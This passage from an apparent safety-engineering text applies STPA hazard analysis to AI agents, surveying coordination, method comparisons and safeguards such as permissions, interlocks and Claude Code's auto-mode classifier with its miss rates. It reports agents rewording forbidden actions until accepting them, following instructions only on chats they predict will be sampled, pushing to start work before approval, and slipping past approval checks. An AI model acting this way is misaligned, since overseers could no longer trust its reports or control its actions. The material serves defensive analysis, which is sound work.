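| The platform must not delete a volume until the migration agent has released its locks on the volume and that copy. | The cleanup agent takes "detached" to mean "unused". |
| The platform must protect that copy from deletion until the company has made another. | Two deletions each rely on the other volume. |
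| The platform must check these conditions when it carries out the deletion, and an approval must lapse if the volume has changed. | A command waits in a queue. |
| The reviewer's screen must show any migration and the date of the verified copy. | The reviewer approves without knowing about the migration. |

The lock matters even when a verified copy exists, because the migration agent may also be moving that copy, which may no longer be complete.

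The first four constraints hold whatever the reviewer decides, but the last depends on the reviewer and would not be enough by itself, because a person can overlook a migration that is on the screen. The analysis replaces a vague instruction to approve deletions carefully with conditions that a program can test and a list of what the reviewer must be able to see.

Each new constraint can create new dangers, so the analysts have to return to step 3. "Release lock" now affects deletions as well as migrations. If the migration agent releases a lock too early, the platform may delete a volume that is still moving [H-1]. If the agent crashes without releasing the lock, unused volumes may accumulate until the storage is full [H-2]. Perrow warned that safeguards add new interactions, and repeating the steps may help engineers find some of them in advance.

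### Several controllers of one process

Three agents give commands to the same storage platform, and none has authority over the others. Leveson and Thomas explain that this arrangement can be useful when controllers must act quickly. For example, several operators may each be able to stop a dangerous operation without asking a superior. But the controllers may give conflicting commands, or each may assume that another is handling a problem.

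Putting one controller above another makes responsibilities clearer, but it can slow the response and make the upper controller depend on the lower one. Designers can also let a controller bypass the level below in an emergency, as when pilots brake manually instead of through the automation. Each arrangement needs a rule about who is in control at a given moment. Leveson and Thomas report that US aviation rules divide some decisions equally between pilots and airline operations centres, and that confusion over who was deciding has contributed to accidents.

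Basic STPA can find these conflicts by examining each controller's model of the others, but it gives limited guidance on finding them. Kip Johnson's 2017 doctoral thesis, *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, adds steps for examining how decision-makers who depend on one another work together. The extension, STPA-Coordination, uses four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements that good coordination may need. Johnson applied it to flying unmanned aircraft alongside other military and civil aircraft. He also applied a version for accident investigation to a 2003 incident in Iraq, in which a Patriot missile hit friendly forces.

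Coordination is more than communication, as Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML*, emphasise. The migration agent could announce every move to the cleanup agent, and the two could still come into conflict if no rule said which of them should give way. Four of the nine elements lead to useful questions about the storage system:

| Element | Question about the cleanup and migration agents |
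|---|---|
| Authority | Which agent gives way when both want to act on the same volume? |
| Communication | How does the cleanup agent learn that a move has begun? |
| Predictability | Can it tell how long the volume will stay detached? |
| Common understanding | Does "detached" mean the same thing to both agents? |

The migration lock is enough to answer the first two questions if the platform enforces it and the cleanup agent can read it. The third question remains open because a week-old lock could mean either a slow move or a crashed agent. Someone has to decide how long a normal move takes and who investigates when one takes longer.

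People have similar problems when they share control with automated systems. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA-Coordination to study a Norwegian military course in which operators managed up to three drones. The operators alternated between directing the mission and handling the drones. They sometimes misjudged whether a message was an order or a suggestion from an equal, especially when changing roles. They were also unsure which sensors the drones would prioritize and whether a drone would continue its task. Stensrud and colleagues recommended displays that show authority and task status more clearly, as well as training in realistic situations.

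Another MIT thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, develops a related extension called STPA-Teaming and links its results to decisions about the system's architecture.

### How the work grows

The basic table of unsafe control actions grows in proportion to the number of commands. The storage system has eight commands, so analysts must consider 32 combinations of command and type. A new agent with two commands adds eight more combinations, however many agents the system already has.

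Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, give the example of a system with five components and 20 control actions. If analysts find one unsafe control action of each of the four types for each control action, and four loss scenarios for each of those, they have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios to write and maintain. The paper says the number can grow exponentially, but at 16 scenarios per control action, doubling the number of control actions would only double the total, to 640. That is still a lot of work for a small team, and the total could be higher because a control action can have several unsafe control actions of the same type.

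The number of possible contexts grows much faster. Suppose that six yes-or-no facts could affect a deletion:

- whether the volume is attached;
- whether a migration is under way;
- whether the storage is nearly full;
- whether the backup agent is running;
- whether a complete and current copy exists elsewhere;
- whether someone has already approved another deletion of the same data.

These facts have 2^6, or 64, combinations. A seventh fact doubles the number to 128, and 20 facts give more than a million. A new component that adds one fact doubles the number of contexts for every command that fact could affect.

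Analysts can avoid writing a row for every context by starting with the hazard and asking which facts matter to it. For H-1, the row "No complete and current copy exists elsewhere" covers 32 of the 64 contexts, and the row "A copy exists, but someone has approved another deletion of the same data" covers another 16. The remaining 16 do not lead to H-1, so two rows are enough. Leveson and Thomas always start with the hazards because they consider it hopeless to list every possible flaw in a complex system and then check whether each one could lead to an unsafe control action.

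This shortcut depends on the analysts knowing which facts matter. If they forget that someone may have approved another deletion, they will classify 16 dangerous contexts as safe. Listing every combination would not reveal the error, because the forgotten fact would be missing from the list too.

Grouping components also saves work. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with a simple diagram, for example by treating two or three pilots as one flight crew, and adding detail later. But if the storage company's analysts grouped the three agents under "storage automation" and stopped there, they would hide the conflict between cleanup and migration. Before they finish the analysis, they need to separate any components that can change the same thing.

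Comparing controllers to find coordination problems adds work, which can grow with the number of pairs. Analysts can leave out pairs whose controllers cannot affect each other, but only after checking for indirect connections such as shared files.

There are few published figures for how long all this takes. Pennington and colleagues recorded 54 hours for modelling one STPA-Coordination example in a standard engineering language. In the example, uncrewed aircraft accompany a crewed one. The time per item changed from step 2 to step 4, which they linked to a greater need for creativity and knowledge of the system. At that rate, even a small company could analyse its storage agents once, but it would also have to update the analysis as the system changed.

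STPA links each constraint to a scenario, an unsafe control action, a hazard and a loss, and recording these links makes the analysis easier to update. If the storage company adds an agent that compresses old volumes, analysts can find every constraint that relies on a verified copy and check whether a compressed copy still counts as one.

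## How well STPA works, and its use on AI systems

To test whether STPA finds the right hazards, different analysts can apply STPA and an older method to the same system without seeing each other's work. This is a better test than checking for traceable links between losses and constraints, which do not prove that the analysts found the right hazards. Researchers have run this comparison on a car's collision-avoidance system, and the US nuclear regulator ran a related test on control systems with hidden flaws.

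### STPA and FMEA on the same car system

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts start by asking how each part of a system could fail and how that would affect the whole, then rank the failures. In STPA, they start with the losses they want to prevent.

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. None of the researchers had helped to develop STPA. Sulaman had already analysed the system with STPA, and Beer then applied FMEA without seeing those results.

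| | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Found by both methods | 13 |
| Found only by STPA | 9 |
| Found only by FMEA | 8 |
| Total | 30 |

STPA found 22 of the 30 hazards and FMEA found 21. Both found software errors, although some earlier papers, including work by STPA's developers, had said that traditional methods could not. Of the hazards that only one method found, STPA found all those caused by interactions between components, while FMEA found more of those caused by component failures. STPA also explained causes more fully, especially communication errors such as a delayed command.

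These differences may come from the analysts as much as from the methods. Only one analyst applied each method. Beer had about 20 years of industry experience, while Sulaman had five years of research experience. The system was also fairly simple, so the study provides little evidence about systems with hundreds of components.

The overlap gives a rough idea of what both analysts missed. FMEA found 13 of STPA's 22 hazards, or 59%. If it found the same share of all hazards, its 21 hazards imply a total of about 36:

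22 × 21 ÷ 13 ≈ 36

On that estimate, there were about six hazards that neither method found. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by catching two samples of animals and counting how many appear in both. The true number of missed hazards is probably higher because analysts, like reviewers, tend to miss the same difficult cases.

### Flaws that nuclear engineers had missed

*Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) led by John Thomas, co-author of the *STPA Handbook*. Thomas and his colleagues taught STPA to NRC staff and gave them descriptions of real control systems. Professional teams using standard methods had overlooked flaws in these systems that later caused incidents. The staff learned this only after they had finished.

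Participants first analysed one system individually. In later workshops, random groups of two to eight people analysed two systems from the nuclear industry. Every group found real flaws, and groups of about four or more gave the most consistent results.

The trial is good evidence that beginners can use STPA to find flaws nobody has pointed out to them, but much weaker evidence that STPA is better than other methods. The organisers chose systems in which the older methods had already missed something, so those methods could not have done well in the comparison. No other group used FMEA or simply read the same descriptions carefully. Participants could also ask an STPA expert about the method as they worked.

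The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies, compared five methods, including FMEA, fault trees and STPA, according to the Idaho National Laboratory (INL). Thomas and colleagues cite this 2013 work as evidence, independent of STPA's developers, that STPA can be more effective at finding hazards with systemic causes. EPRI also worked with Sandia National Laboratories to develop HAZCADS, which combines STPA with fault trees, one of the older methods.

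*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also favours STPA, this time over Functional Hazard Analysis, which examines how each of a system's functions could fail. Together, the comparisons provide stronger support for using STPA alongside the older methods than for replacing those methods with it.

### Objections and replies

STPA gives no probabilities, though regulators often need to know how likely an accident is. FMEA at least produces a ranking. In the version that Sulaman and colleagues used, analysts score each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and detectability, then multiply the scores. But the ranking can mislead. A catastrophic but very unlikely failure could score 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, while a minor but likely one that is equally hard to detect could score 2 × 4 × 3 = 24.

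Leveson replies, as she does when objecting to fault trees, that software doesn't fail at random. Analysts can use STPA to find scenarios, and probabilistic methods to estimate the likelihood of those that have usable data. NRC staff considered the two approaches complementary, and NEI, the US nuclear industry's trade association, combines them in its guidance, NEI 20-07. Combining them gives analysts a fuller list of scenarios to estimate, but it doesn't supply the missing failure rates for software.

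NRC staff were also concerned that the results depend on who does the analysis. They had no criteria for judging whether an analyst was competent or an analysis good enough. This matters most when a plant has no backup system of a different design and its safety case relies on the claim that STPA found every significant hazard. The staff believed their current verification methods would be inadequate in that case.

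Supporters of STPA recommend teams with varied expertise and a trained facilitator. The results from larger groups in the NRC trial support this advice, but a good team can still overlook a hazard. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) say they know of no hazard analysis technique that can guarantee a complete list. An organisation should therefore treat STPA's results as a minimum list of hazards, and keep backups that would still work if the analysts had missed one.

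The method also takes a lot of work. A full training course lasts 80 hours, and Sulaman and colleagues found the search for causes hard because it produced so many. Thomas and colleagues reply that early analysis reduces later redesign. That is plausible for a control system that will stay in place for years, but a company that changes its software every week would have to keep repeating the analysis.

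An STPA control structure will soon be out of date if it isn't updated as the system changes. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on Leveson, recommend regular audits and a safety review of every change. These reviews rely on a person making the change and knowing to report it, so they work less well when components change their own connections.

### What AcciMap and FRAM add

Two other methods also treat an accident as a product of the whole system. AcciMap, developed by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen and his colleagues, maps the causes of an accident across levels, from government and regulators down to managers, staff and equipment. An AcciMap of the Überlingen collision could link unclear international rules, the company's tolerance of one controller working alone, and the telephone that did not work that night.

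STPA can include the same organisations, but AcciMap makes it easier to show influences that are not commands, such as competition or a shrinking budget. AcciMap is less useful for finding a dangerous command in advance, because it usually starts from an accident that has already happened.

In the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), developed by the psychologist Erik Hollnagel, analysts describe the activities needed to do a job and record each activity's input, output, preconditions, resources, timing and what controls it. They then look for how ordinary variations could combine. For example, a colleague's rest break, a maintenance job and a late aircraft may each be manageable, but together they could leave a controller with too little time.

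FRAM therefore shows how people normally adapt their work, including adaptations that prevent accidents. STPA covers these adaptations less because it is designed to find commands that lead to hazards. Unlike STPA, FRAM does not lead directly from a hazard to a constraint that a program can enforce, so a company might use FRAM to learn how its reviewers really work before drawing the control structure for STPA.

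### From AI models to the systems around them

Roel Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) made an early case for applying Leveson's ideas to AI. Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, argues that design choices in a model or algorithm cannot make an AI system safe on their own, and that analysts also need to examine where people use the system, whom it affects and which institutions govern it. The paper doesn't test whether STPA finds more hazards in AI systems than another method would.

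Safety engineers accept that people will make mistakes, so they design the surrounding system to prevent or limit the harm. In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) propose doing the same for AI agents instead of relying only on training to make them behave well.

They describe several reasons agents are hard to make safe. Small changes in wording can greatly change an agent's behaviour. An agent may correctly reject a forbidden action, then reword its description of the action several times until it accepts the action. It may also take a series of steps that are each harmless but together amount to an attack.

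*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* is a position paper, so it offers no measurements of how often these problems occur or how well its proposals work. Barrett and colleagues go further by working through a control loop in which people supervise a process that contains an AI system. Their example is an imaginary intelligence agency whose agent monitors chats and flags possible bomb threats. Staff check samples of its work and adjust its instructions. The causes they identify include:

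| Part of the control loop | How control could fail |
|---|---|
| Staff decisions | Staff depend on the agent, so they don't correct its mistakes. |
| Staff's process model | Staff don't realise that the agent has abilities their safeguards were not designed for. |
| Commands | New instructions take so long to reach the agent that people planning attacks have changed how they communicate. |
| The agent | It gives more weight to privacy than to flagging threats. |
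| Feedback | It predicts which chats staff will sample and follows its instructions only for those. |

The feedback problem is especially serious for human oversight. If the agent can tell which chats staff will check, staff can't use good results on those chats to judge the rest. Checking more carefully would not help unless staff also made the sampling unpredictable.

A reviewer can also make the system less safe. In one of Barrett and colleagues' scenarios, the agent finds patterns that predict threats better than the search terms that staff chose. The staff notice that it has stopped flagging some of those terms, assume it is malfunctioning, and force it to return to the worse method.

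The study shows that STPA can organise many concerns about AI in a form that engineers can use. But the agency in the study is invented, and Barrett and colleagues did not compare their framework with others. They point to Simon Mylius's 2025 analysis of an AI coding agent, which found that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. Their own work leaves out interactions among several agents, which are the main source of emergent unsafe actions.

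The Gradient Institute's 2025 report on governed multi-agent systems concentrates on those interactions. "Governed" means that one organisation controls how all the agents are set up and deployed. Reid and colleagues identify six failure modes, and each corresponds to something that an STPA team could look for in a control structure:

| Failure mode | What happens | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
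| Cascading reliability failure | One agent's error spreads to others. | Feedback that nobody checks |
| Communication failure | Agents lose or misread information. | Missing or ambiguous feedback |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models fail on the same input. | Controllers and checks with a common cause of failure |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce one another's mistakes. | Process models that depend on one another |
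| Deficient theory of mind | An agent makes wrong assumptions about what others know or will do. | A wrong model of another controller |
| Mixed motives | Agents pursue separate goals and get a bad joint result. | Conflicting responsibilities |

Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually increasing the possible impact. This complements STPA, which can identify a dangerous combination but not estimate how often agents will produce it. Tests can estimate this, but only for the situations that testers create. The AI studies so far give good reasons to use STPA, but they have not measured what share of dangerous interactions STPA finds in groups of agents.

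### Language models as analysts

Language models could reduce the effort STPA takes by filling in its long tables. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues built a tool that divides the work between a model and ordinary software (*Who Analyses the Analyser?*, 2026). The model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. The software then creates an entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. For each entry, the model must either describe a danger or explain why that type does not apply.

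The tool was run with models from five companies on three systems: automatic emergency braking, a medical infusion pump and a drone landing controller. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, while Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. Changing the random seed usually made little difference to a model's total, so most of the variation came from the choice of model.

Each command has only four entries, so Claude Sonnet 4 must have covered at least 46 commands per system on average, while GPT-4o could have produced its total from as few as 12. Some of the difference may therefore arise in the control structure, before the search for unsafe actions begins. If a model leaves out a controller, the software creates no entries for it, and the finished table still looks complete.

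A higher total isn't necessarily better, since some entries may be trivial or wrong, and every entry adds to the work of checking the analysis. At three minutes each, 183 entries would take more than nine hours to review, and a reviewer who read them all could still fail to notice a missing controller.

Tetteh and colleagues added eight automated checks for problems such as missing types of unsafe action, vague words like "adequate", and safety standards that do not appear on a reference list. If the checks find an error, the tool won't produce a PDF or email the report unless an engineer gives a written reason for overriding the block. The engineer can still read the faulty analysis and correct it.

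The researchers also gave the model 21 rules for good analysis and tested them with 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes such as invented citations. The rules raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had no significant effect. However, an analysis can be precise, well cited and properly formatted and still miss the most important hazard.

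Comparing several models could reveal some omissions. The tool first compared the labels that models gave to each item, and reported complete disagreement when they used different names for the same controllers. The improved version measures how many words two descriptions share:

similarity = words in both descriptions ÷ words in either description

It counts two items as a match if their similarity is above 0.4. "Late braking command" and "delayed deceleration order" score zero, although they describe the same danger. When the researchers used another language model to compare meanings, the share of matches was 43 to 61 percentage points higher. They regard this higher share as an upper limit, since the model may also match items that differ in important ways.

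Agreement between models helps analysts decide what to examine first, but it doesn't show that the agreed list is complete. Models trained on similar material may overlook the same hazard, which would be a common-cause failure in the analysis. A fairer test of quality would give models and human teams the same system, with flaws known only to the testers, then count the flaws each group missed and measure the time people spent checking the results.

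### When nobody can list an agent's actions

STPA requires analysts to list the commands each controller can give. The storage system in the worked example had only eight commands, but an agent with an unrestricted command line can write new programs as it works, which makes its commands hard to list. Its process model is also hard to list because it depends on instructions, files and messages that change during the task. Bellay and colleagues note that engineers can in principle check every pairing of state and action in a deterministic agent, but can't do so for an agent built on generative AI.

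Agents can also change the control structure. Five agents have 20 possible one-way connections (5 × 4). If each connection can be open or closed, there are 2^20, or about a million, possible diagrams, and more if an agent starts another agent. A correct diagram may become wrong within hours without anyone having approved a change.

Much of STPA still works for AI agents. Analysts define losses and hazards by what people need to protect, so they don't need to know everything an agent might do. For example, "The system must not pay a customer more than the agreed limit" is a valid constraint whether the agent is making errors, acting maliciously or working as intended.

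To identify unsafe control actions, analysts can examine the commands that other systems accept instead of trying to list what the agent might attempt. Bellay and colleagues recommend restricting agents to well-defined interfaces and specialised languages. If a payment service accepts only "pay", "refund" and "cancel", analysts have to consider each command against STPA's four types of unsafe control action, which gives 12 combinations however complicated the agent is. This works only if the agent has no other way to move money.

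A short list of commands doesn't prevent harmful combinations, such as the payments that together exceeded the company's cap in Ma and colleagues' simulations. The analysts therefore need constraints on each command and on the combined result, such as the total paid to one customer.

Analysts can handle unpredictable process models by assuming that an agent may give any command available to it at any time. This fits STPA's worst-case approach but makes loss scenarios less informative. Analysts can show that a refund would be dangerous, but they may not learn from the analysis why an agent would issue one or how often. Testing groups of agents can help answer those questions.

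Connections need similar treatment. Analysts can start with one diagram in which every connection is open unless something outside the agents blocks it, rather than drawing a million. They can also treat starting an agent, sharing a file and granting access as control actions. An agent might start another without passing on its spending limit, for example, or leave a shared file open after the job has finished. If monitoring reveals a connection that should have been blocked, as in the OpenAI test in which supposedly isolated agents communicated, the analysis no longer describes the system.

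STPA's results become less specific as an agent is given more freedom. If an agent has an unrestricted command line and an administrator's password, the list of unsafe control actions includes anything the password allows. A list that broad is little help to a reviewer judging the next command, but it is a good reason for the company to take the password away.

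## Safeguards that do not depend on a reviewer

Taking an administrator's password away from an agent protects the system whether or not anyone is watching. Safety engineers have long preferred measures of this kind. The US Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) ranks five ways of dealing with a hazard, from most to least effective. Under the standard, engineers should move down the list only when the better options are not feasible or don't reduce the risk enough. The table applies the ranking to the fictional storage company whose cleanup agent deletes unused volumes.

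| Measure | At the storage company |
|---|---|
| Remove the hazard by choosing another design | The cleanup agent moves unused volumes to cheaper storage and has no delete command. |
| Change the design to make harm less likely or less severe | The platform keeps deleted volumes for 30 days. |
| Add a safety device | The platform refuses to delete a volume unless a verified copy holds its latest data. |
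| Add a warning | The screen tells the reviewer that a migration is under way. |
| Rely on procedures and training | The reviewer must read the migration log before approving. |

Human approval belongs mostly in the last row because it works only if the reviewer follows the procedure correctly every time. The standard advises against relying on procedures and training alone when a hazard could kill or permanently disable someone, or cost $1 million or more. It also states that no amount of training or warning can justify rating a hazard as eliminated.

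The standard treats software as less critical when a separate controller, such as a person, must complete its commands, but only if the system also has redundant, independent protection.

The ranking is based on engineering judgement rather than measured miss rates. A badly designed safety device can be worse than a careful reviewer, and engineers can only design against hazards they have foreseen. Still, the ranking is consistent with the evidence that reviewers miss many dangerous actions, including most of the commands planted in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers.

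### Narrow permissions

An agent acts through an account, and the operating system or cloud service blocks any action the account doesn't have permission to take. These limits hold even if the agent misunderstands its instructions. Claude Code, for example, can write only in the folder where the user starts it and in that folder's subfolders, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026).

Permissions are often too broad because nobody knows exactly what a task will need. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a way to find unnecessary ones by running the task with all n permissions, then n more times, leaving out a different one each time. The method flagged all 314 malicious sets of rules in its test and 3 of 85 harmless ones. But a permission that one task doesn't need may be essential for another. Removing permissions one at a time can also mislead when either of two would be enough, because each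 looks unnecessary while the other remains.

Broad permissions are also easy to overlook. *TerraProbe* (2026) describes ten AI-assisted repairs to cloud settings that passed every automated check without fixing the problem. Nine left unrestricted access in place. People widen permissions for convenience, too. Anthropic found that among Claude Code users who had written rules approving commands in advance, nearly all had a rule broad enough to allow practically any command.

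*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends testing both what permissions block and what they allow. An ordinary account must fail when it tries the prohibited action. An account with special access must succeed at the one action it exists for but fail at similar destructive ones. Some rules can't be written as permissions. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) gives the example of "never commit secrets", which depends on what a file contains, while permission patterns only cover things like commands and locations.

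### Interlocks

An interlock blocks an action until a condition is met, the way a microwave oven won't start until its door is closed. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested one on agents that develop financial strategies. In 22 of 30 cases, the agents asked to start building a dataset before review and approval were complete. The interlock stopped all 22 requests, and without it all 22 went ahead. The test gave the agents a reason to start early, so agents may try this less often in ordinary work.

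A written rule offers less protection than an enforced one because it works only if the agent follows it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared written rules with an enforced gate in front of destructive operations. The gate refused requests in 5 of 90 steps. All of these requests came from the same coding agent, which tried seven times in one step. With neutral instructions and no gate, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. Most runs were safe with or without the gate, so a company could easily conclude from a short trial that it didn't need one.

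An interlock fails when its condition is wrong. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a control system for companies' agents, issues permission for one exact action on one exact target. When its developers deliberately gave it an overly permissive policy, it issued a valid permission that let an agent take a protected server out of service. The storage company's interlock would fail in the same way if it accepted Sunday's backup as a copy of Monday's data. The platform must also check the condition at the moment it acts, which the slow Enactor in the AWS outage did not do.

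### Limits and automatic pauses

A limit on rate or quantity reduces the harm without anyone needing to identify the bad action. Suppose a payment service sends no more than £50,000 a day to any new recipient. If agents try to make forty payments of £9,000 to the same wrong account, the service stops after five, and the company loses £45,000 instead of £360,000. The service has to check the total and reserve the money in the same step, or two agents acting at once could both spend what remains of the limit.

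Limits cause false alarms because they apply regardless of why an agent is doing something. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), one rule required agents to change strategy after more than three identical requests, since repetition can mean that an agent is stuck in a loop. The rule also flagged an agent that had good reason to reread a list of labels while adding to it. Lists of permitted recipients caused more false alarms. In 15 of the 22 runs with false alarms, the user had approved the recipient in ordinary text, but the list didn't reflect that approval.

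An automatic pause stops work when a warning sign appears, before anyone has diagnosed the problem, as the five-second trading halt did in 2010. Claude Code pauses and asks the user what to do after its automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, the program ends. But dangerous actions that the check misses don't count towards either total. A pause can also leave work half finished, for example if a migration agent stops before releasing its locks.

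### Reversible actions and staged release

Delaying a deletion can turn a critical action into one that people can undo. GitLab deleted a production database in 2017, and *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) bases its tests of destructive data operations on that incident. If the storage platform hides a deleted volume for 30 days before erasing it, a customer has that long to notice. The delay doesn't help if nobody notices in time, and the hidden volumes take up space, which increases the risk of storage filling up.

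Software can also try an action before making it permanent. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a tool that does this for coding agents' commands. Caper saves a copy of the agent's workspace, runs the command without network access, and gives a language model a short report of what changed. It keeps the changes if the model approves them; otherwise, it restores the copy and sends the agent the reason. In 682 tasks that each contained a possible harm, the agent caused that harm in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and 19.7% without any approval step.

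Restoring a copy cannot recall a password or payment that has already left the system, so Caper blocks the network during the trial run. Wu and colleagues also tested a tool that lets the agent see its changes afterwards and undo them itself. Harm occurred in 21.2% of tasks, which was no better than with no approval.

Staged release limits how many people or systems a mistake can reach. Anthropic released Claude Code's auto mode, which includes an automated check, in stages. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview on one plan, and Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, dates the launch to 24 March. Anthropic made it the default for several plans in August. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Before the August change, outside testers attacked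 the check with synthetic cases, and Anthropic's improvements reduced its miss rate on those cases from 12% to 7%.

A small first stage contains few of the possible pairs of agents, so a company needs to keep watching for harmful interactions at each later stage, even if the first went well.

### Fewer connections

Removing a connection prevents every harm that would have travelled along it, including harms nobody has thought of. Claude Code has an optional sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and network addresses its commands can reach. But useful work often needs those connections. Anthropic acknowledges that users must configure the sandbox for each new capability and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. Users may then open more connections than they need, or stop using the sandbox.

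A company should also test whether the isolation holds, since the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated from one another. Reid and colleagues point out that when agents from several organisations share a marketplace or the open internet, some failures can't be controlled by any single organisation. A company can restrict its own agents, but it can't remove connections between other companies' agents.

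### How Claude Code's automated check works

Most of these safeguards require someone to decide in advance what to allow. An automated check can instead judge each action against what the user asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes such a check in unusual detail. Some actions skip it:

- Tools that only read or search files run without a check, as do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
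- The agent can edit files in the project folder without a check, because version control lets people review and reverse the edits.

A classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks other actions, including most commands, web requests, changes to files elsewhere and starting another agent. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. It doesn't receive the results of the agent's actions either, because these may contain hostile instructions. But without those results, if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

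The classifier works in two stages. The first is fast, outputs only yes or no, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the slower second stage reasons through the same information and can overrule the block. If the block stands, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue.

The classifier also runs when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives its task as if a user had written it, so an action the user never wanted could look authorised. The classifier examines the task before the second agent receives it, while the user's original request is still visible, and can refuse it. When the results come back, the classifier reviews everything the second agent did, in case hostile text misled that agent. This later review can only add a warning, after any harmful action has already happened.

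### What the March results show

Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 real actions from its employees' work, 52 real dangerous actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to the wrong place.

| | False alarms, real actions | Misses, real dangerous actions | Misses, synthetic attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms (1 − 0.4/8.5), but it also reverses about 11% of the correct blocks on real dangerous actions (1 − 83/93.4). This trade-off makes sense for routine work, where 850 false alarms per 10,000 actions would drive users away. For a few kinds of irreversible action, a company might prefer to keep the first stage's block and accept the extra interruptions.

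The 17% figure is about nine misses out of 52. If the 52 were a random sample of dangerous actions, the 95% Wilson interval for the true miss rate would be about 9% to 30%. The result is therefore good evidence that the check catches most actions of this kind, but the sample is too small to show whether it misses one in ten or one in four. The same calculation for the synthetic attempts gives a much narrower range, 4.4% to 7.3%, but those attempts cover only one kind of danger.

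The 52 actions were also not a random sample. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing. If those are also harder for the classifier to recognise, the true miss rate is higher than the rate measured in the test, and no interval calculated from the 52 cases can correct for this.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

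Vague requests are a serious weakness of auto mode. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on tasks that deliberately left the limits of the user's permission unclear. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions (81%) that went beyond what the user had authorised. This is consistent with the 17%, because the researchers built their cases around the hardest distinctions. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 actions were of kinds that skip the classifier, so a better classifier would not have stopped them.

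### When each action is acceptable

A check that judges one action at a time can miss a harm that no single action causes, as when the five agents in Ma and colleagues' simulations together exceeded the company's cap on compensation. Suppose that the cap is £10,000. With a separate limit for each agent, the only way to guarantee the total is to set every limit at £2,000 or less:

limit for each agent ≤ limit on the total ÷ number of agents

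A limit on each payment low enough to keep the agents' total within £10,000 would block a reasonable payment of £3,000, while a higher limit would let them overspend. A more sophisticated check would have the same problem unless it also counted what the other agents had paid. A running total in the payment service solves this, because the service can allow the £3,000 payment and still reject any payment that would take the total above £10,000.

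Claude Code's classifier can see the agent's earlier actions in the same session, which gives it more context than a check that sees one action alone. But it can't see other sessions, so two employees' agents could still each delete one of the last two copies of a customer's data. The storage platform is the natural place to prevent this, since both commands have to pass through it.

### Checks that fail together

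Claude Code's agent and its classifier are both Claude models, so they may misinterpret a request in the same way. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier prevents the agent from passing on its mistake, but both could still make it separately. A second classifier built on a similar model could share the error too. If two classifiers each missed 17% of dangerous actions, independent misses would let about 3% past both. The beta-factor model puts this at about 9% if half of each classifier's misses had a shared cause. Anthropic's March article doesn't report how often the agent and classifier make the same mistake, or compare the classifier with one built on another company's model.

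Using different models may not be enough if they all see the same information. Wu and colleagues created 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote files. With five approval systems that read only text, harm occurred in between 63% and 94% of the tasks, compared with 72% for an agent with no approval system. The 63% was for auto mode, but Wu and colleagues ran its classifier on an OpenAI model, so the figure is not a result for Anthropic's own classifier. It does show that harm still occurred in most tasks when the check used a different company's model.

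Caper used the same OpenAI model but also showed it what the command had done, and harm fell to 8%. False alarms also fell. On matching tasks with harmless tools, the model blocked 62% when given only the conversation and 1% when also given the effects. Wu and colleagues designed these tasks to hide the harm from anyone reading the command, which favours their tool. The comparison still suggests that a company adding another check should give it information the other checks lack.

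## Which actions a person should approve

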